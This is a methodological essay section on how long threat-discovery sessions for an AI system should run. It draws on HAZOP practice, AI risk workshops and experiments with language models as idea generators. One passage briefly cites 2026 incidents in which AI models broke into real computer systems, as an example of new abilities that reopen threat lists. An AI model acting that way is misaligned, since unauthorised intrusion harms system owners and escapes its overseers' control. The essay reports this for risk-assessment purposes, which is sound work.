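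At these rates, a team would find a severe route in about one such block out of 125, so it is hard to learn from experience whether final blocks are worthwhile. A chair could see dozens of them produce no severe route and reasonably conclude that they are never worthwhile, even though their benefit is on average several times the effort they take. The methods for estimating what is missing don't solve this either, because there are too few severe routes to work from. If 12 of the team's 70 routes were severe, nine of them named once and one named twice, the Chao1 estimate of the total would be 52, but the small-sample version would give 30.

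Severity is a reason to spend more time on threat discovery overall, but not to keep the same people on the same question. A large enough harm outweighs any number of hours, so the argument from severity could justify a session of almost any length, but it applies equally to other ways of looking for threats. If the fresh team's unusual routes are just as likely to be severe, its first ten minutes are worth 6 hours, compared with 4.8 for the first team's sixth block, and the company should still hand over to the fresh team after 50 minutes.

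The exception is when severe routes are more common for one question than another. Suppose billing, a new question, would yield 1.0 unusual routes in ten minutes, one in 100 of them severe, while ordering has fallen to 0.4, one in 20 of them severe. The team would choose billing if it only counted new routes, but it should stay with ordering, which would be twice as likely to add a severe one.

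## Evidence from hazard and AI risk workshops

Those calculations used invented figures, and records of real sessions would be more useful to a chair. Engineers have long held structured meetings to look for hazards in chemical plants and on oil platforms, and researchers have recently begun holding workshops on the risks of particular AI systems. These meetings resemble a threat-discovery session much more than the brick task does, but the people who run them have seldom measured them as carefully.

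### How a HAZOP team works

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a widely used industrial method. About five to eight people go through the drawings of a plant one pipe or vessel at a time, following steps like those in the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011). The designer explains what a pipe is for and how it should behave. The chair then reads out a guide word such as MORE, and the team asks what could send too much liquid through the pipe, what would happen next and whether the existing safeguards would be enough. If the problem looks likely and serious enough to need action, the team records it, assigns it to someone and moves on without trying to solve it.

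The chair moves on to the next guide word when the current one needs no more discussion, and to the next pipe when the team has gone through all the guide words. The study ends when the team has covered the whole plant, regardless of how many problems it has found. A slow half-hour on one pump is no reason to stop, because the team will have a new question to consider at the next pipe.

A team could go through the steps of the hospital's ordering system in the same way. At the step where the system approves an order, LATE might lead the team to think of an urgent drug waiting behind routine supplies, and NONE to think of a cancelled delivery of a drug with no substitute. Each guide word makes the team change direction at a set point, whereas people listing uses for a brick have to notice that they are stuck and think of another approach themselves.

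### Advice on hours and fatigue

Western Australia's Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety considers HAZOP studies mentally exhausting and thinks a tired team is more likely to miss things (*Human factors in the HAZOP process*, 2024). It recommends taking frequent breaks and spreading the meetings over several days instead of running past normal working hours. It also recommends giving members the technical information in advance so that they have less to absorb in the meetings. It says the facilitator should notice when people need a rest, and when a problem deserves more time or has already had too much.

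The department also suggests a follow-up session, or some time at the start of the next meeting, for ideas people have had since the first. This is consistent with the argument for a short second meeting.

This advice is sensible, but the Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety doesn't specify a number of hours or give figures for how quickly a team's performance falls. A chair can't tell from the advice whether a team finds as many hazards in the sixth hour of a day as in the first, or half as many.

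### Findings per hour

Turner (2018), a safety engineer, tried to replace this kind of received wisdom with data in *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops*. Turner surveyed senior colleagues at British engineering contractors and predicted from their answers that a study day would last about six hours and ten minutes and cover 4.2 drawings of process equipment, and that a team would get through its worksheet faster as the study went on.

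Turner describes an eight-day HAZOP for an offshore oil and gas development. Twelve people attended throughout, including the facilitator and a scribe, and 15 others came for parts of it. The days averaged seven hours and 13 minutes, about an hour longer than the survey suggested. The team covered nearly nine drawings a day, twice the expected number, although nobody noted how many of them showed process equipment. Days and sessions tended to get shorter in the second week. Turner suggests that people were getting tired, or that they could see they would finish on time and stopped working as hard.

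In about 58 hours, the team made 46 recommendations, or one every 75 minutes. This measured rate is an average over the whole study. The team recorded only when its sessions started and stopped, so the recommendations could have come evenly or mostly in the first three days. Turner searched the literature and found no earlier study that had timed individual entries. The closest, from 2011, timed five studies by section of plant. A section took about three hours on average, and the first one took twice as long. Briggs and Reinig expected a slow start like this on an unfamiliar problem.

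Turner's remedy is for the scribe to write a start time beside every line of the worksheet, including breaks, and for someone to score each line afterwards. A new and fully worked-out hazard scores 1, a partly copied one 0.5, and a cross-reference to an earlier line 0.1. The score is then multiplied by

1 + 1.5*n*,

where *n* is the number of recommendations that the line led to. The weights are provisional, but they separate the pace of a study from its value, much as yield differs from fluency. Suppose a team writes six lines in an hour early on, all new hazards, and 12 lines in an hour late in the week, all cross-references. Its pace has doubled, and the value of an hour's work has fallen from 6 to 1.2. If hazard studies do speed up, as Turner's colleagues believe, that could be why.

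In Turner's example of such a record, a team spent about 52 minutes on what might cause no flow in the first section of a plant. It recorded six hazards, and the last took about as long as the first. The time for each line includes discussing the hazard as well as thinking of it, so the team could still have been running out of ideas. To measure its yield, a threat team would need to record when someone first mentioned each route, separately from the time spent discussing it.

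### The companion-chatbot workshops

The most useful AI workshops for this question are those that Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) held in Cambridge, Oxford and London and described in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. Most of them concerned a fictional chatbot for companionship and emotional support. Participants imagined that they worked for the company developing it and wrote their ideas on a shared digital whiteboard. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) reports that eight of these workshops, with four to seven people in each, involved 45 practitioners and produced 244 distinct risks. Each workshop lasted an hour and 45 minutes and produced about 30 risks on average.

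The groups spent part of their 105 minutes listing benefits, sorting everything into categories and proposing a remedy for each risk. In the workshops with no prescribed method, only the first half was for generating ideas. Many of the results are also not complete threat routes. Govers and colleagues asked for enough detail that a developer could design a remedy, and gave "sycophantic relationships with the companion" as a good example. The practitioners' risks that Zhou and colleagues reproduce include "Possibilities of scams" and "Difficulties in legislating effectively". For the first, a threat team would still have to work out how the chatbot leads to the scam.

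Zhou and colleagues describe these sessions as starting from a blank slate, with no risks supplied. But in Govers and colleagues' table of participants, only five of the chatbot workshops, with 26 people in total, had no AI tool that could suggest ideas, so at least 19 of the 45 practitioners must have had one. The 244 risks most likely came from nine workshops, because nine in the table together had exactly 45 participants, 15 men and 30 women, matching Zhou and colleagues' figures. In that case, the workshops averaged 27 risks each, and only three of the groups worked without a tool. People still did most of the work, since the tool directly supplied fewer than a quarter of the final ideas.

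These results don't show when the risks appeared. Govers and colleagues do not report when each risk came up, how many came up in more than one workshop, or how many participants were still adding at the end. Without knowing the overlap between groups, we can't estimate how many risks every group missed. Describing the risks as "distinct" doesn't resolve this either, because neither paper explains how the researchers merged duplicates.

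Groups turned to the AI tool mostly when they had run out of ideas or were running out of time. One participant found it helpful "whenever we as a group got stuck", and another used it to fill gaps "if time was getting short". This suggests that some groups got stuck before the end, while others still had work to do when time ran out. A third participant said that people were less critical of the tool's suggestions when they were under pressure, which is a reason not to leave checking until the last ten minutes.

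Running out of ideas was a particular problem in four further workshops, about a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. The two groups that worked without the tool found 42 risks, or 21 per group, while the three equivalent chatbot groups found 80, or about 27 per group. A system that decides who gets a kidney is unlikely to have fewer ways to cause harm than a chatbot. The table of participants lists nobody from health or life sciences in the kidney workshops, so these groups probably ran out of ideas because they lacked relevant knowledge. Including a transplant nurse would probably have helped them more than another hour.

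### Early and late rings

Some groups used a method called the Futures Wheel, which gives a rough test of whether later risks are more original. A group writes the AI system in the middle of the board and its immediate consequences in a ring around it. The group then adds a second ring of what would follow from those consequences, and a third ring of what would follow from the second. Because groups fill in the rings in order, third-ring risks tend to come later. Five raters, drawn from a pool of people in law or AI engineering, scored each risk.

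| System and ring | Risks | Plausibility (1–5) | Severity (1–5) | Novelty (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, first ring | 33 | 3.69 | 3.40 | 1.83 |
| Chatbot, second ring | 50 | 3.55 | 3.44 | 1.71 |
| Chatbot, third ring | 28 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 1.80 |
| Kidney system, first ring | 14 | 3.79 | 3.95 | 1.93 |
| Kidney system, second ring | 14 | 3.68 | 3.88 | 1.89 |
| Kidney system, third ring | 6 | 2.72 | 3.52 | 1.84 |

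Plausibility fell from the first ring to the third for both systems, and novelty did not rise for either. Experiments with bricks did not show whether unusual ideas become less plausible as a session goes on. These ratings suggest that remote risks become less plausible without becoming more unusual.

The evidence is weak, though. The kidney system's third ring contains only six risks, and the margins of error are wide. A third-ring risk depends on two earlier consequences having happened, so it would seem less plausible than a first-ring risk even if someone had thought of it in the first minute. Groups using the Futures Wheel are also supposed to add an idea only if everyone agrees it is plausible, which could remove the strangest suggestions before anyone rates them.

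The number of risks does not clearly fall either. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave five teams of young chatbot users a list of the practitioners' risks and had them fill in three rings of their own. The teams added an average of 5.2 risks in each ring. They were still adding risks in the third, but the published account doesn't give the time spent on each ring or on the whole exercise.

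Govers and colleagues also had groups use empathy mapping, which involves imagining what one particular person would see, hear, think and feel. For the chatbot, this produced risks that raters found more plausible, more severe and slightly more novel than those in any ring of the Futures Wheel. For the kidney system, it produced risks rated less severe and less novel than those in any ring. Changing the method can therefore matter as much as moving from early ideas to late ones, but no method was best for both systems.

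### What AI developers have committed to

Companies don't specify in their written policies how long such sessions should last, and few mention looking for new kinds of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria. Nearly all scored 0% on having a process for finding new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. The few developers that scored above 0% wrote, for example, that red-teaming might turn up new risks or that they might test for "emerging risks". Most of the policies cover two to four known areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

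These scores measure only what companies have promised in one document, so a company could hold a threat-discovery session every month and still score zero. The assessment also used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Still, these policies give an outsider no reason to expect a session of any length.

HAZOP may also be hard to apply to the most capable AI systems. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers developed such methods for bounded systems that behave predictably. A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a plant's drawings, its parts interact in complicated ways, and many of its harms appear only after other companies build it into their products. They suggest that a team could either work through a list of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, or start from a harm and work backwards to possible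 causes. Both approaches would give the team a series of narrower questions, as the drawings do in a HAZOP. The hospital's ordering system is an easier case because the team can draw the route an order takes.

### Whether short workshops stop too soon

Hazard teams in industry spend days on a single study, far longer than a 105-minute workshop. This does not necessarily mean that the workshop ends before the unusual routes emerge.

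| | Length | People | Output | Working time per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a brick | 10 minutes | 1 | 13.6 uses | 44 seconds |
| Chatbot workshop | 105 minutes | about 6 | about 30 risks | 19 minutes |
| HAZOP | 58 hours | 12 | 46 recommendations | 15 hours |

(The last column adds up everyone's time. The HAZOP figure leaves out the 15 people who attended only in part.)

The entries in the table aren't equivalent, because a use for a brick takes a few words, while a HAZOP recommendation comes from examining the plant and finding many parts safe. But the HAZOP team spread its 58 hours over 24 sections, an average of two hours and 25 minutes each. If it applied ten guide words to a section, each got about 15 minutes, not much longer than the students had for the brick. At that pace, applying six guide words to each of ten steps in the hospital's ordering system would take 15 hours,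 so a team with two hours would get through only eight of the 60 questions. It would miss routes because it never reached most of the questions, and spending longer on the first eight would not help.

The chatbot groups asked a few broad questions instead. In the brick experiment, originality had nearly stopped rising after eight minutes, so 105 minutes looks more than long enough, although workshop members have to share it. In a group of six, each person can speak for about 17 minutes on average, or about nine if only half the meeting is for generating ideas. Members can think while others talk, but waiting for a turn interrupts their thinking. A workshop may therefore give each person little more useful time to come up with ideas than the students had alone at a keyboard.

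Threat routes also take longer to build than uses for a brick. Someone has to know that the pharmacy holds two days' stock of a drug, someone else has to know that the software ranks suppliers by speed, and a third person has to connect the two facts. That could take an hour of conversation, and no brick experiment would reveal it. This is the best argument for a longer session, but it applies only when the participants know the relevant facts, and the kidney groups probably did not.

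Later rings were not more novel, and some groups were stuck before the end, so on balance the evidence gives little support to the idea that unusual routes come late simply because they need time. More time looks worthwhile when a team still has parts of the system to examine or knowledge to combine. Otherwise, new people or new information would probably add more than extra time.

Better records could settle whether 105 minutes is too short. Several teams would each work on the same system for about three hours, after writing separate lists, while someone noted when each new route first came up. Specialists who had not attended would then score the routes in shuffled order for novelty, plausibility and severity. It would be most informative to compare a tired team's third hour with a fresh team's first hour, counting the time spent on its briefing. If the third hour produced more good routes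 that were not already on the list, 105 minutes would be too short.

Such an experiment would have to be large, because good routes are rare. If the last half-hour produces one unusual, plausible and severe route in every two sessions, 20 sessions would yield about 10, and chance could easily make it 6 or 14. Starting with existing recordings would be easier. Govers and colleagues recorded and transcribed the discussions, so they may be able to work out when each risk came up. Companies that run their own exercises could do the same, but Govers and colleagues cite a review that found non-disclosure agreements generally keep red-teaming practices hidden.

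### Reopening the list when the model changes

However long a session lasts, its list describes the system as it was that day. Engineers can repeat HAZOP when they modify a plant, and the drawings show them what has changed. A new version of an AI model may look the same to the hospital but be able to do things the old one couldn't. A list that was complete when the team wrote it may therefore be incomplete after an update.

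The incidents Anthropic described in 2026, in which its models broke into real computer systems, are an example. A team that had assumed the hospital's system could only place orders would have no reason to list routes that begin with the system breaking into a supplier's computer. Once a model can do that, the team has a new question to consider about every connection between the ordering system and another computer.

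A new ability can also revive a route that the team had considered and rejected. Suppose a route has five steps. Given the steps before it, each of four has a 90% chance of happening, but the fifth has only a 1% chance because the model is bad at it. The chance of the whole route is

0.9⁴ × 0.01,

or about 0.7%, and the team might reasonably cross it off. If the next version of the model succeeds at that step half the time, the chance rises to about 33%.

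The team should therefore keep a list of the routes it rejected and why it rejected each one. HAZOP teams also dismiss some causes as too unlikely, and the New South Wales Department of Planning requires them to record every decision. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a company's list of risks include the assumptions behind it and the changes between versions. When a new model arrives, one person can then look for the rejections that depended on something the old model couldn't do, which takes much less time than reconvening six people.

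That check would find only routes that somebody had already imagined, so the team would still need a short session on what the new abilities make possible. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends updating risk models with the results of tests, incidents and red-teaming. Any of these could prompt such a session, so the team would not have to wait for a new version. Developers have promised little of this in writing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, none of the 12 developers scored above 10% for a commitment to use red-teaming findings to revise its account of how harm could happen.

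## Experiments with language models as idea generators

The team could also put its question to a language model, which can write hundreds of candidate routes over a lunch break. A model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and picks each one using probabilities calculated from all the text so far, including its own earlier answers. It doesn't tire, so it can keep adding entries at much the same pace. However, the share of entries that are new tends to fall during a session, and timing the entries doesn't measure that decline.

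Someone who wants 100 ideas from a model can ask for all of them in one conversation, where the early ideas may pull the later ones towards the same subjects. Or they can open ten conversations and ask for ten ideas in each. Nothing carries over between the conversations, but they all start from the same question and the same probabilities, so they may all begin with the same few ideas.

### One long conversation or many fresh starts

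By 2024 researchers had noticed that separate conversations with language models converge on similar ideas. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured this convergence separately from the narrowing within a conversation. They had 99 people each list ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did the same in 99 conversations, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, did so in another 99. The researchers had a model label every idea by its fitness goal, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, using 28 categories in all.

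| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories in ten first ideas, one from each session | 14.3 | 8.7 | 4.2 |
| Categories in ten ideas from one session (estimated) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Combinations of categories in 100 ideas | 59 | 40 | 31 |
| Combinations of categories in about 990 ideas | 208 | 89 | 68 |

(The second row is a rough estimate from the average rate at which each session added categories.)

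Within a session, the models narrowed about as much as people did. Each idea has three category labels, but each further idea added only about one new category. The models differed from people mainly across sessions. The first ideas from ten separate GPT-5.6 Sol sessions covered only 4.2 categories, when ten identical ideas would have covered three. Ten fresh starts by people covered more categories than one person's ten ideas, whereas one conversation with a model covered more than ten fresh starts, presumably because a model avoids repeating ideas already in the conversation.

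The last two rows show how quickly fresh starts saturate. Between the 100th and 990th ideas, people added a new combination for every six ideas, and GPT-4o added one for every 18. These combinations are broad, so GPT-4o was running short of kinds of product, but not necessarily specific products.

Making GPT-4o choose less likely tokens raised its total only from 89 combinations to 97, and a stronger setting produced gibberish. Giving each conversation a different character to write as, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised the total to 208, the same as for people, but made each conversation narrower. Deng and colleagues then had the model draft ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and then write them out in full. Together, the characters and the revision step gave 240 combinations in 83 conversations, compared with 196 from 83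 people. A similar revision step did not help people. These figures do not measure the quality of the products.

### Repeated wording and the length of a list

The opposite of sorting ideas into broad categories is to count two ideas as the same only if their wording matches. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) did this in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, giving them ten versions of the request 100 times each. GPT-5.1's answers were 99.5% unique, while Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, repeated specific phrases in 64% of its outputs. The 99.5% figure overstates the variety of ideas, because a planter described in two ways counts as two ideas.

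The models also differed in how much they wrote. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 14 uses on average, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gave more than 150. The choice of model explained 51% of the variation in length and the wording of the request only 4%, though no version asked for a particular number. Where a list ends depends mostly on the model, so it is weaker evidence that ideas are running out than a panel falling silent. The team should therefore ask the model for more ideas and count how many are new.

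A few runs are also not enough to judge a model. Grok 4.1 ranked third for average originality but produced 66 of the roughly 120 most original lists. Haase and colleagues recommend at least 50 runs to find out how often a model does exceptionally well.

### The serial order effect in models

Language models seem to show a serial order effect. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, cite three earlier publications for the claim that models' later responses tend to be more novel. At least one of these studied GPT-3, a model several generations old, alongside 42 psychology students. Haase and colleagues' originality scores can't confirm the effect in newer models because the scores are averages over whole lists.

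The effect may have a different cause in models than in people. Once a model has listed its most likely answers, it has to use less likely ones to avoid repeating itself. This is compatible with the narrowing that Deng and colleagues found, since the tenth fitness product can be more unusual than the first even if both are gadgets.

As people list ideas, they slow down, which soon cancels the gain in originality. A model hardly slows, so only repetition and nonsense can cancel its gain. That is a reason to let a model's list run much longer than a person's, though the list may still contain few outstanding ideas. When Domanti and colleagues compared GPT-4o with 81 students, the model's average originality scores clustered around the middle of the students' range and reached neither extreme.

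### Periodic changes of subject

If a long run narrows in range, changing the subject might widen it again. *Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026), published in August and corrected in October, tested this with base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each run started from a single sentence, and the program made the model keep writing for 4,500 tokens. Without interruption, the models soon got stuck, in one case repeating "Highly recommended" for some two thousand tokens.

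In the runs below, the program discouraged literal repetition and inserted text every 300 tokens. When the inserted text introduced a new subject, it was an opening such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". Another model, Claude Opus 5, rated short passages for surprise from 0 to 10, with the inserted text left out.

| Inserted every 300 tokens | Earlier text kept | Earlier text deleted, except the first sentence |
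|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.60 | – |
| A paragraph break | 1.47 | 2.07 |
| "And so, as before," | 1.08 | – |
| A new subject | 2.90 | 3.75 |

These controls suggest that the new subject produced the gain, not the break in the text or the penalty on repetition. The model also did better without its earlier text. In other runs, reinserting the first sentence or a passage from earlier in the run was no better than inserting nothing. Choosing when to insert text by monitoring the model's output worked no better than inserting it at regular intervals.

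These scores need correcting, though, because the program rotated the same four openings and the models began repeating what they had written after each one. When the subject changed every 150 to 300 tokens, between 65% and 80% of the passages that followed were mostly copies. The judge was given only the previous 600 tokens, so it often scored a copy as a surprise. Without the copies, new subjects still added about 1.2 points compared with inserting nothing. In a repeat of the experiment with ten new first sentences, they added 0.8. But in that repeat, the advantage over a paragraph break was only 0.5 without copies, which could be chance, so the comparison with the most important control is less certain than the table suggests.

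The gain also fades. When the subject changed every 900 tokens, surprise fell from about 3.2 just after a change to 2.0 about 750 tokens later. The surprising passages also didn't make the whole document better. When the earlier text was kept, the judge rated the whole interrupted text less surprising than an uninterrupted one.

Another of Ono Filho's tests is more relevant to listing threats, because a list doesn't have to be coherent the way a story does. The model had to write rules for packing items into as few bins as possible, and a program checked every rule. Runs interrupted with a different suggestion each time produced an average of 5.1 distinct working rules, compared with 1.8 for uninterrupted runs, but the best rule from the interrupted runs was no better. For a threat team, that would mean more usable candidates but not necessarily a more important one.

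Deleting the earlier text helped here, while Deng and colleagues' fresh conversations kept producing the same ideas. These results would be consistent if a fresh start helps only when it begins from a different point. Deng and colleagues changed the starting point with characters, Ono Filho did so with new subjects, and a threat team could name a different part of the hospital system each time.

### Networks of simulated participants

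In September 2026 Zhou and colleagues reported a method that finds its own starting points for listing the risks of an AI system. It begins with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, user and regulator. For each role, a language model names other people who influence the AI system or are affected by it. A program merges similar roles, and the process repeats until no new role appears or it reaches a set number of rounds. The model then plays each role, reading the risks passed on by linked roles before listing risks itself. The arrangement that worked best was a small-world network, which has tight clusters of roles and a few links between clusters. The method then ranks each risk by who raised it, and one ranking favours roles that connect separate clusters, such as a parent or a clinical pharmacist.

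The researchers tested this on the companion chatbot from the human workshops and compared it with simpler methods. The novelty scores come from five specialists' ratings, converted here to a five-point scale.

| Method | Novelty |
|---|---|
| One model, asked once as an expert | 2.32 |
| Several simulated participants, no designed network | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles | 2.36 |
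| Small-world network, 30 fixed roles | 3.12 |
| Random network, roles expanded from five | 3.22 |
| Small-world network, roles expanded from five | 3.48 |

(All four network rows use the ranking that favours connecting roles.)

The extra roles seem to have mattered more than the shape of the network. With only five roles, the small-world network scored about the same as a single request to one model. Adding roles raised the score by 1.1 points, while replacing a random network with a small-world one raised it by about 0.3.

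A more serious limitation is that the novelty scores cover only risks that people had also thought of, so they can't show whether the simulated participants found any that people had missed. Zhou and colleagues compared the systems' output with the 244 risks that people had named in the workshops, and evaluated only the risks that matched. The systems together matched 108 of the 244, or 44%, but any single system may have matched far fewer. One of the top-scoring risks, unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot, was already in the published literature.

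A second experiment tested the output as a starting point for people. Five teams of young chatbot users read the practitioners' list and added an average of 15.6 risks per team. Six more teams read a list from the simulated participants and added an average of 21.1. All of the difference was in the second and third rings of the Futures Wheel. But there were only 11 teams, and the researchers counted and classified the added risks without rating their quality.

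### Using a model before or after one's own thinking

Both groups of teams read a list first, so the experiment doesn't show whether people should think for themselves before they see one. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this question in *Timing Matters*. They had 60 people write arguments for a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half could use it only after writing at least three ideas of their own.

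People who used the model from the start wrote ideas closer to its suggestions than people who wrote their first three ideas before seeing any, with average similarity scores of 0.90 and 0.65. The score combines an idea's overlap with every suggestion the person received, so it can exceed 1 and can rise when someone asks for more suggestions. Some of the difference was built into the experiment, because the second group's first three ideas couldn't draw on the suggestions.

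The second group wrote more ideas, 5.6 on average against 3.9, but the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.063). It also spent longer on the task, about 12 minutes against ten, so the groups differed less in ideas per minute than in total ideas. Qin and colleagues found no clear difference in the variety of each person's ideas, but people who started alone felt more confident in their creativity and more responsible for the result.

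This is modest evidence for writing first, but it agrees with the experiments on fixation, and the order has no downside for a threat team. Members can write their own lists, read the model's list, and then spend a few minutes adding any ideas it prompts.

### When to stop a machine run

Since a model can go on indefinitely, a stop rule has to come from cost, and much of the cost is likely to be the time specialists spend checking its output. Suppose each candidate route costs *g* to generate, and a share *q* remains after a program removes duplicates. A specialist checks each remaining candidate at a cost of *h*, and a share *v* of those turn out to be new and valid. A batch of *n* candidates then costs *n*(*g* + *qh*) and yields *nqv* valid new routes, so each one costs

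(*h* + *g*/*q*) / *v*.

If generating text takes little time, *g*/*q* stays small until nearly every candidate is a duplicate. Until then, the time required depends mainly on how long each check takes and how many candidates pass it.

The figures below are invented. Each batch has 100 candidates, generating them costs as much as five minutes of a specialist's time, and each check takes four minutes.

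| Batch | Left to check | Valid new routes expected | Total cost in minutes | Minutes per valid new route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 12 | 245 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 4 | 125 | 31 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 65 | 65 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 45 | 150 |

If a route is worth two hours of work, the team should stop after the third batch. A free model wouldn't change that, because checking alone would take 133 minutes per route in the fourth batch. Halving the time per check would justify a fourth batch, because the total would fall to 83 minutes per route.

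The team may do better to change the prompt before then. Writing a new prompt about billing takes moments, whereas a new human team would need a briefing. If a new prompt would yield one valid route every 40 minutes, the team should switch after the second batch. It should end the whole run only when no untried prompt seems likely to yield routes worth the time they take.

One batch with no valid routes is a poor reason to stop. If batches averaged one valid route each, about 37% would contain none, but three in a row would be empty only about 5% of the time. The specialist can also save time by first checking ten random candidates from a large batch. If one in five candidates were valid, all ten would fail only about 11% of the time, so ten failures are a good reason to skip the rest.

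The program that removes duplicates must compare each candidate with the whole list, or it will count old ideas as new, as Ono Filho's judge did. The team also should not use the overlap between runs to estimate how many routes are missing, because runs of one model can all miss the same routes, just as a panel made up only of software engineers can.
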